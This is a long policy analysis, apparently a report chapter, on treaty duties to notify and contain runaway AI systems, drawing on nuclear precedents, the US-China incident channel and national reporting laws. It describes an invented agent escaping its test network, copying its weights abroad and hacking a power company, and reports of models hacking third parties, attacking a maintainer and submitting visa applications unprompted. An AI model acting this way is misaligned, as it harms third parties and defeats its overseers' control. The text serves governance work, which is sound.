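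*Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) applies states' due diligence obligations to AI. On this approach, if a government learns that a company on its territory has lost control of an AI system that is attacking foreign power stations, existing law already requires it to do what it reasonably can to stop the system.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, spelled out the rule for hazardous activities in its 2001 articles on prevention. The articles call on the state where a danger originates to prepare contingency plans and to notify other states of an emergency without delay. These duties are close to the two in Article 2. But the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through "physical consequences", so a government could argue that they do not apply to stolen data. Many governments have also chosen to stay vague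 about how the general rule applies to computer networks.

The law on what follows an incident is even less settled. Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that legal scholars have neglected mitigation, compensation and the attribution of responsibility when AI causes harm across borders. A treaty on runaway AI would add the details that the general duty lacks, such as a deadline and a rule about which government must act.

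### Why a warning may not be enough

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American AI system has broken into Chinese servers by accident. Beijing may believe this and still have to decide whether to wait, block foreign traffic or attack the machines running the system. If Washington has also promised to stop the system, Beijing has a reason to wait and can check whether the intrusions decline. Frankel linked the duties to notify and to render harmless in the same way when he designed his system for destroying missiles.

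The developer also has resources the victim lacks, including the access keys, the records of what the system did and staff who know how it behaves. If the treaty required only a warning, the developer's government could send one and leave the victim to contain the system.

One recent case suggests that, without agreed duties, governments coordinate poorly even when they agree that the conduct is wrong. Users of Grok, an AI chatbot, made sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. A commentary in Just Security calls this an easy case because child sexual abuse material is not protected expression anywhere, but concludes that the global response still failed. The comparison is only partial because Grok was not a runaway system: people asked it for the images.

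There is also an argument for agreeing on the text before a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, examine how a crisis could lead to global coordination. Their institute, Chatham House, recommends that international bodies keep draft or binding commitments ready for particular situations, because improvising everything would probably take too long.

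### Article 2 rewritten for AI

The following text is an illustration of what such a commitment could look like, and its time limits are arbitrary.

1. This article applies when an AI system acts outside the bounds that its developer or operator authorised, or in a way that neither can explain, and when at least one of these conditions holds:
   - neither the developer nor the operator can confirm that it is able to stop the system;
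   - a copy of the model weights has left the developer's control, and the model could help someone to cause grave harm;
   - the system is acting on computers in the other Party's territory, and the other Party could mistake this for an attack.
2. A Party that learns of such an incident notifies the other within one hour. It does not wait to establish the cause.
3. The notice states, as far as the Party then knows, which system is involved, what it can do, where it is acting and what the Party has done to stop it. The Party sends updates every six hours until it has contained the system.
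4. The Party with jurisdiction over the developer must contain the system. A Party with jurisdiction over the operator, or over computers on which the system runs, must stop it there.
5. A Party that must act makes every effort to do so immediately and without causing damage. Each Party keeps the necessary means ready and tests them every year.

### The trigger

Two of the three conditions in the illustration come from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They started from 27 candidate criteria, which they found in AI laws, incident databases and the emergency rules of other fields, and kept eight. An assessor goes through them in order:

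1. Was AI a cause of the incident? If the evidence is thin, the incident stays under review while investigators look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? No field is out of scope.
3. Does the incident meet one of three conditions for immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern? The assessor adds up the harm from related incidents if they have a common cause and occurred within about 30 to 90 days of each other, depending on the kind of cause.
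5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and has that harm reached either of the top two levels, "severe" and "catastrophic", on a five-level scale?
6. Do governments have to work together to contain the incident or respond to its spread?
7. Has it caused permanent harm with consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a danger elsewhere?

The outcome is escalation, an alert or no action. Escalation mobilises an international response, while an alert only provides information or support. A near miss can lead to an alert but not to escalation.

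The three conditions for immediate escalation apply before anyone has confirmed harm. The first is that an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that someone has taken the weights of a model that would add significantly to the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed containment. The third is that the developer lacks a "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system.

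Assessors cannot wait for confirmed harm in these cases. The developer is usually the first to see the theft or the loss of control but cannot see what happens afterwards. Gomez and Machado (2026) point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that by the time someone else confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require governments to report any case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks.

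The illustration adopts the conditions on stolen weights and lost control. It leaves out help with weapons because a chatbot that helps a terrorist may be working within the bounds its developer set, in which case the incident is misuse rather than a case of runaway AI. The word "confirmed" matters in a treaty because a developer that only hopes its shutdown command has worked would already have to report. Gomez and colleagues also dropped intent from their criteria, partly because people can rarely establish it at a first assessment.

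The condition about mistaking an incident for an attack adapts the 1971 requirement of a risk of nuclear war. None of the eight criteria covers the risk of such a mistake. They measure harm and spread, which suits governments that want to manage a shared danger. Between rivals, however, a harmless intrusion that looks like an attack could be more dangerous than a damaging one that everybody understands.

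An invented case shows how the trigger works when the facts are clear. An American developer is testing how well an agent finds security flaws. A faulty network setting lets the agent escape from the test network and copy its model weights to rented servers in Singapore. From there it breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. No customer has lost power, but the intrusions continue even after the developer cancels the agent's access keys.

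Under the eight criteria, the assessor escalates this incident at the third step because AI caused it and the developer cannot confirm that it can shut the system down. Without that step, the case would probably still qualify under the sixth, because the intrusions cross borders and somebody in Singapore has to cut off the servers. The incident also meets all three conditions in the illustration. The United States would have an hour to tell China which model had escaped, that it could find and exploit software flaws and was operating from Singapore, and that the developer had cancelled the model's keys and contacted the company that rents out the servers.

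The case is plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, each disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties, according to the Center for American Progress.

In a hypothetical borderline case, a Chinese freight broker uses an agent to find cheap shipping rates. The agent guesses a password and downloads price lists from an American port company. Two days later the broker notices, stops the agent within minutes and confirms that no copy is running. None of the conditions for immediate escalation applies, because the harm is minor, is not spreading and has only small permanent effects. If agents from other developers might do the same, the incident counts as a near miss and leads to an alert.

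If the agent had also taken price lists from a Canadian port, the assessor would have found confirmed harm in two countries. On a literal reading of the sixth criterion, that is enough for escalation, however slight the harm. A treaty that used this criterion would need to set a minimum level of severity.

The illustration does not handle the case well either. Its condition about mistaken attacks covers a system that "is acting" on the other side's computers, and the agent had stopped before the broker told anyone. But the port company may have reported the break-in meanwhile, and a password guessed from a Chinese address looks like espionage. That suspicion would remain after the intrusion ended, so a notice would still be useful. The drafters could write "is acting or has acted", but then every agent that guessed a foreign password might require a message between governments, and the few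 serious warnings could get lost among the trivial ones.

The two governments would have to decide where to draw this line. The Center for American Progress recommends that they define a "genuine security threat" from AI, a phrase from a post by China's state television, starting with a narrow definition and widening it over time. The recommendation is about a threshold for slowing AI development, but the same approach would suit a duty to notify.

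Tests on real incidents do not settle how well the eight criteria would work for runaway systems. Gomez and colleagues tried them on ten cases, of which five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The five escalated cases were a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used an AI model, the Grok images, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. None involved a runaway system. The closest case was a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work; it led only to an alert.

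### What a notice would contain

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lists what a warning must contain, which the 1971 agreement does not. Governments adopted the convention in Vienna five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and according to the International Atomic Energy Agency it entered into force a month later.

The convention requires a state to report an accident in two stages. The state must "forthwith" tell the agency and the countries that the accident may affect what has happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" supply the information in the left-hand column below. The right-hand column illustrates what the same items could mean for a runaway AI system.

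| Nuclear accident | Runaway AI system |
|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | When the system left its bounds, and on which networks |
| Facility or activity | Model, developer and operator |
| Assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop | Suspected cause, and what the system may do next |
| Characteristics of the radioactive release | What the system can do, how many copies are running and whether the weights have left the developer |
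| Weather and water conditions that affect the spread | Networks and software that the system could enter |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Traces that would help the other side to find the system on its own machines |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Keys cancelled, servers cut off and flaws repaired |
| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Expected time to containment |

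A state has to supply only the data "then available" to it and must add to them as the emergency develops. It may give an "assumed" cause, so it can report before it has a full explanation. India apparently thought it needed a full explanation before it could say anything about its missile landing in Pakistan. Each state must also keep a point of contact available at all times. For AI, this would mean an official who can reach the right engineers at a developer at any hour.

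The recipient of a nuclear notice may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence. An AI agreement would need a stronger rule, because a description of the software flaws a system is exploiting would also help an attacker.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* imposes no duty to contain the accident. Its sister treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), does not add one, since it deals with help for a state that needs it. Governments could leave out such a duty because a burning reactor contaminates its own surroundings first, so the state where it stands has every reason to put the fire out. A runaway AI system may do all its damage abroad, in which case its home government has less reason of its own to act. This is perhaps the best argument for making containment a legal duty.

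The convention also suggests that states will accept only limited duties. Its mandatory rules cover any nuclear reactor "wherever located" but not nuclear weapons, and notice of other accidents is voluntary. Governments kept their warheads out of the mandatory duty even just after Chernobyl, and they might do the same with military AI.

### Which state must act

Article 2 binds the state that owns the weapon, but private companies own most advanced AI systems. The 1986 convention covers accidents at the facilities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction or control, so a government must give notice even if a private company runs the reactor.

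The illustration follows this approach and gives the main duty to the developer's state, because the developer knows the model best. The government would answer for its own failure to make the company act, rather than for the company's conduct. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* discusses, for military AI, how a state can also bear responsibility in connection with what private actors do. In either case, the government needs legal power to give the company orders.

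Developers who publish their model weights for anyone to download cannot switch off a stranger's copy when it goes wrong, so containing it would fall to the states where the operator and the machines are. The illustration gives those states a duty too, but it binds them only if they have signed. In the case of the escaped agent, Singapore would be bound only by the general duty to prevent harm.

### How much effort the duty requires

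The 1971 standard of "every effort" is stricter on its face than the International Court of Justice's "all means reasonably available". If an American developer could stop an escaped agent only by switching off its model for all customers, "every effort" would probably require the shutdown. Under the court's standard, the government could first assess how much damage the agent was likely to do and what the shutdown would cost, which would take time.

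The words "without causing damage" limit the duty to contain. Cutting off a rented server might also disconnect a clinic that uses the same machine. The illustration also doesn't allow a state to break into foreign computers to delete a runaway system, and a government that tried this could easily look like the attacker.

It is also hard to say when the duty ends. Gomez and colleagues distinguish halting the harmful process, which an assessor can usually judge within hours, from regaining control of the system, which may take days or weeks to confirm. In the case of the escaped agent, the United States might report on the first evening that the intrusions had stopped, but need another two weeks to account for the copies of the weights. Until then, Gomez and colleagues say, assessors should assume the worst outcome that fits the evidence. The duty to send updates should therefore continue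 after the attack appears to be over.

### Whether a duty that nobody can fulfil is empty

A sceptic could object that a government cannot usefully promise to contain a system it has no means of stopping. Such a promise might even do harm if a rival relied on it.

Part of the answer is that an obligation of conduct requires a developer to try to contain the system, not to guarantee success. Containment can also succeed in part, whereas a missile either arrives or does not. A developer that shuts down nine of ten copies and tells the other government where it last saw the tenth has reduced the danger and given that government information that could help it find the remaining copy.

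The duty may also require a state to prepare. A government that must make every effort during an incident can do little if it has no list of developers to call and no power to order a shutdown. On the stricter reading of "every effort", this lack of preparation would itself be a breach. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, likewise recommends that decision-makers define their emergency powers in advance.

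Preparation matters more for AI than for slower emergencies. Gomez and colleagues note that governments take hours or days to coordinate across borders, while harmful content can spread much faster through networks of AI agents. Containment then depends on automatic mechanisms set up beforehand. Stock markets already have such mechanisms. In 2010 a chain reaction between trading programs briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within fifteen minutes, and regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

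The nuclear record, however, shows that a duty to make every effort need not lead to preparation, since the United States never fitted its nuclear missiles with a means of destroying them after launch. The illustration therefore requires each side to keep the means of containment ready and test them every year. A rival could then ask for the date and result of each test. European Union financial law provides a model, requiring banks and other financial firms to set targets for how quickly they can restore critical computer systems after a failure, and to test whether they can meet them.

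Governments would find this clause harder to accept than the rest. Their armed forces would probably object to a remote shutdown for military AI, as Strategic Air Command objected to destruct charges, because an enemy might learn to trigger it. The objection is weaker for commercial systems, since losing one for a day would not leave a country defenceless. But an agreement limited to civilian AI would not cover the case that Article 2 fits best, Ruhl's malfunctioning military system in the South China Sea.

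## The case for a warning channel without a duty to contain

A government that would never promise to contain a runaway AI system might still agree to warn of one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has designed a channel for the United States and China on that basis. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh set out provisional recommendations for it in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published soon after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Officials on each side would be able to reach technically capable counterparts quickly when an AI system goes wrong, and neither government would take on any enforceable commitment.

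### The IAPS proposal

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event that endangers human life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The cause may be a malfunction, unexpected behaviour, misuse, or an outsider compromising the system. Slow problems, such as a decline in a model's performance, do not count.

This definition covers misuse as well as runaway AI systems, but only when the incident is severe. The escaped agent in the Chinese electricity company's computers would probably qualify, because it could cause a blackout. The freight broker's agent, which copied price lists from an American port company, would not. This limit keeps trivial messages out of the channel, but it also excludes a harmless intrusion that looks like the start of an attack, even though Elmgren and Koh give the risk of misinterpretation as a main reason for having a channel. To cover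 such cases, the two governments would have to expand the definition to include incidents that the other side could mistake for an attack, regardless of the damage they do.

The channel would carry technical facts about incidents. Officials would not use it to establish who was responsible, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. Elmgren and Koh want a standard template for notices, which would save time much as the 1976 message codes did for nuclear incidents. They also propose three tiers to determine when the governments use the channel and how it operates in each case. Between emergencies, officials would exchange routine messages to keep the line working.

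The channel would cover dangers that both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. The two governments would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. However, the victim of an intrusion may not know at first whether a state is behind it. If Beijing mistook the escaped agent for an American operation, it might consider the incident outside the channel's scope just when a message could correct the mistake. This limit on scope works only if the sender, who knows that nobody ordered the intrusion, decides whether the channel covers the incident.

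Elmgren and Koh would give the channel to civilian agencies, because they think political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. In one possible arrangement, the State Department, which already runs the American half of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, would lead on the American side. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the U.S. government's main point of contact with leading AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before their release. Because the foreign ministry lacks technical expertise, they also consider putting the Cyberspace Administration in charge. A notice could then reach technical staff without first going up the political hierarchy.

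Existing hotlines are poorly suited to warning of AI incidents. The telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and an AI agent could break into many machines in that time. The officials on the call might not be able to judge what a report of stolen model weights meant. The two governments also have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents. China has left some American hotline calls unanswered, and a new line might not change that.

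IAPS has a separate plan for what happens between and after emergencies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue with four functions:

- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
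- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, with both military and civilian members. Godek and Elmgren adapt this structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see some value in taking part.

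A review after each incident could put some of the same pressure on governments as a duty to contain. American officials who let an agent run for three days would know that their Chinese counterparts would ask why at the next meeting. American and Soviet officials could ask each other similar questions in the Standing Consultative Commission, but they could also point to a written duty. The IAPS plan has no such duty, so Chinese officials could complain that the Americans had been unhelpful but could not accuse them of breaking a promise.

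### Why promise so little

Elmgren and Koh call a voluntary channel "among the lowest-cost instruments available to either government". It would need some trained staff at each end, a template and regular practice. The containment duty in the illustrative article would cost far more, because each state would need legal powers over its developers and would have to test each year the means of shutting down their systems.

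A voluntary channel is also easier to negotiate. China has demanded concessions for joining such arrangements before, and American officials may fear that it would do so again. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, since neither could then treat its participation as a favour. They see signs of this in the reaction to Mythos, a model whose developer, Anthropic, limited its release because of its strong hacking abilities. Mythos appears to have prompted the Trump administration to tighten oversight of advanced models, and has worried Chinese specialists. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

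Suspicion can obstruct talks, as an earlier attempt shows. In 2024 a large American delegation travelled to Switzerland as part of an effort to set up an emergency line for AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then U.S. national security adviser, said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". A warning channel without a duty to contain would not restrict any capability, so Chinese officials would have less reason to suspect it.

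The two governments can still make some commitments despite their distrust. That November they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Each can keep that promise by giving orders to its own armed forces, but a duty to contain would require it to control private companies, possibly during an emergency.

Elmgren and Koh also want the channel to avoid benefiting one side more than the other. This matters particularly to the United States, which believes it is ahead. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump said of sharing AI with China, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. To prove that it had contained a system, an American developer might have to explain how the system worked and how it had escaped, which would help Chinese developers more than a brief notification would.

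Because the channel leaves out attribution, a government could send a notice before anyone had settled who was to blame. But the rule against attribution would have to bar accusations while still letting a sender admit its own part. If Washington reports that an AI agent is breaking into power companies, Beijing can start looking for it, but Beijing has a reason to stay calm only if Washington adds that the agent came from an American developer and that nobody ordered the attack.

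The nuclear record offers some support for voluntary warnings. Moscow reported the K-219 accident quickly although it was not bound to, while India was slow to acknowledge its stray missile despite its 1991 promise. Two cases are not much to go on, but in both, the immediate circumstances seem to have mattered more than whether the government had a legal duty to report.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

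Like the IAPS proposal, the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 involves only a promise to communicate. Almost everything else about the channel is still undecided or unpublished.

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in May to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese and U.S. teams held their first talks in September during trade consultations, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired them, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

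The White House announced the results on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. According to its fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

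China published nearly the same text a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ in two ways. The Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI", and it places the next exchange in November rather than by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference matters little in practice as long as both governments mean the same technology. But neither text defines an incident, and an American official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing call could argue that a malfunctioning shipping agent is not super intelligence.

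The announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify a message, or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. The White House did not name the agencies that would run it, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the responsible Chinese authorities, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026) reported. Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which IAPS had expected to coordinate the Chinese side, may not be in charge.

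In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and UDN calls it a line for major emergencies. Both governments may therefore have a high threshold for warnings in mind, but they have not said what it is.

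Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

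Also on 20 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to the American broadcaster VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. The agreement might make accidents with military AI rarer if both sides kept to it, but it does not commit either side to do anything after one.

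It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Korea Times took this to mean the Shenzhen summit, where the two leaders did discuss AI, but UDN reported that the governments had confirmed a separate session for November 27. Only UDN gave that date, and there appears to be no public account of the session. The governments also do not appear to have published triggers, staffing plans or procedures for following up a notice.

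The two militaries are working on a separate arrangement. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November as a working group on crisis communication and prevention, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The group covers military crises in general, so it might handle a malfunctioning drone in the South China Sea, while an escaped commercial agent would be a matter for the incident channel. If nobody yet knew whose system it was, somebody would have to decide quickly which line to use.

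The AI dialogue is closely linked to the trade talks and could stop if they broke down. The United States and China have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. For now, though, the trade talks give the dialogue regular meetings and the attention of senior officials, which a new technical body might struggle to get.

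### Which incidents the channel would cover

Specialists who spoke to VOA after the September summit expected the channel to cover different things. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or cause heavy losses, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

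Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divided potential incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She added that both leaders should quickly be told of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

The choice of trigger would decide how useful the channel is. Under Triolo's trigger, the freight broker's agent would qualify, and so would many other minor break-ins. If the two sides waited for the harm that Chan describes, the agent in the electricity company would not qualify until the lights went out, when a warning would be too late to prevent the blackout. Sisson's category of deliberate attacks could include attacks ordered by a government, which IAPS wants to exclude from the channel. Bessent has said that the talks could address uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities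 to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Those topics are close to the IAPS list of shared dangers, although he was describing the dialogue and not the channel's triggers.

Triolo also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, and that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. He thought the channel could stay useful during tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the relationship could support much more than the limited results of the September summit. If he is right, rejecting a warning channel would realistically leave the two sides with no agreement.

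The table compares Article 2 with the IAPS proposal and with what the two governments had announced by late November 2026.

| | Article 2 of the 1971 agreement | IAPS proposal | Incident channel as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | No, voluntary | Agreement to set it up; no published duty to use it |
| Trigger | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation and a risk of nuclear war | AI incident that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
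| Speed | Immediately | Faster than existing lines; no time limit | Not announced |
| Contents | Not specified | Technical facts on a standard template | Not announced |
| Containment | Owner must make every effort to render the weapon harmless | No duty | No duty announced |
| Review | None in Article 2; consultation under Article 7 | In the separate standing dialogue | No procedure announced |

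### Whether a warning is enough for the recipient

A warning without a duty to contain may leave the recipient to deal with the system alone, while the developer does as much or as little as it likes.

A warned government can do a good deal to protect itself. If Beijing knows that the escaped agent is working from rented servers in Singapore, it can block traffic from them and ask Singapore to shut them down. If it knows which software flaws the agent exploits, it can have other electricity companies fix them before the agent reaches their systems. It can also tell its cyber forces not to retaliate for what they might otherwise mistake for an American attack.

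A warning can do more to help the target limit the damage from a runaway AI system than from an accidental missile launch. A government that learned of an accidental launch in 1971 could decide not to retaliate, but it had little hope of stopping the warhead. The target of a runaway AI system can disconnect its own machines, repair them and restore lost data from backups.

The value of a duty to contain depends on where the system is running. If an agent still runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can stop it everywhere with one decision, while its victims must each defend themselves, so a warning alone is a poor substitute for containment. The developer would usually have its own reasons to shut the agent down, but a legal duty could make the difference if it hesitated to cut off thousands of paying customers. Once the weights have been copied to machines that the developer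 does not control, it may have little more power over the system than the victims have. A promise of containment is then worth much less, and the victims depend mainly on the information in the warning.

Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be open to a wider scope, closer coordination and more participants as conditions allow, so the two governments could begin with warnings and take up containment once they had some practice. The nuclear precedent is not encouraging on this point, since Washington and Moscow later improved only their messages.

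## The case for national reporting and shutdown powers first

A government can warn a rival about a runaway AI system only if it knows about the system, and a private company usually knows first. Some specialists therefore want domestic law to come before international commitments, arguing that a state cannot promise a rival anything it has no power to require of its own companies.

Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, apply this argument to the planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing. They point out that leading AI developers in the two countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need. Paul Triolo thinks each government would first need domestic reporting rules. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, he told VOA. A threshold such as "any break-in at a foreign power company"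 is of little use if developers can keep break-ins secret.

Governments also need agencies that can act on what they learn. Without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Elmgren and Koh, who designed the voluntary channel for IAPS, accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that this could cause confusion between them. But they argue that waiting for reporting to mature fully "may take too long", because AI risks are advancing rapidly and a channel takes time to establish. They would develop reporting and the channel at the same time.

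Which side is right depends on what the governments promise. A voluntary channel can open before companies are legally required to report incidents, because officials can share whatever they know and companies sometimes tell the government anyway. A binding duty to notify is more demanding, because a government that heard only what companies chose to tell it could keep its promise and still not learn of most incidents.

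### What companies must report, and how quickly

In July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the American and European rules. The comparison does not cover Illinois's SB 315, so the table omits it.

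| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | Deadline | When the clock starts | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | State Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers the incident | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
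| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident has occurred | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Developer learns that its model was involved | Yes, since August 2025 |
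| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Cybersecurity incidents above the lowest of four levels | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure; provincial cyberspace office for most others | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Network operator detects the incident | Yes, since November 2025 |

The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding duties. The starting point listed for New York comes from the governor's office's description of the law. For China, CircleID's *China Tightens Cybersecurity Rules to Curb AI and Infrastructure Threats* gives only the one-hour deadline, which applies to operators of critical infrastructure.

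The rules differ in the invented case of the agent that escaped to servers in Singapore and broke into a Chinese electricity company, without yet causing a blackout. In California, the developer might not have to report this. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists theft of model weights and loss of control among the incidents that SB 53 covers, but the statute counts them only if they lead to death or injury. The developer would have to report the incident if the agent had deceived it to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The result would probably be the same in New York, since Zhang and colleagues describe the text of its law as nearly identical. If the developer also sells the model in Europe and has signed the code, it would have five days to report, because the code treats a model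 copying out its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

Under the Chinese measures, the electricity company would have to report the break-in within an hour of detecting it. Chinese officials could therefore learn of it from the company days before the developer had to tell any American authority. They would know that someone was inside the company's network, but not that the break-in was accidental.

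China's rule may miss the opposite case, in which a Chinese developer's agent breaks into an American company. The Chinese measures concern harm to networks and data, and the developer's own network may be working normally. American federal guidance now distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from what it calls a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Reporting laws written for hacking victims may not cover the developer of the system that did the hacking.

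GCSP suggests a common reporting window of about 72 hours, in line with practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. That may be enough time for a developer to write a useful report, but it is too slow for warning a rival. If developers had 72 hours to tell their government and the government had another hour to tell its counterpart, the warning could arrive after three days of intrusions. A treaty with a one-hour deadline would need a similarly short domestic deadline, at least for a first notice with few details.

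### Whether the United States has a federal reporting duty

Lee and Hedlin wrote in autumn 2026 that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 sets no reporting deadline, and the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described it as voluntary in December.

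The Trump administration has nevertheless told companies that they must report. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, learned that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications to the State Department during a test. The task force responded that companies had to disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

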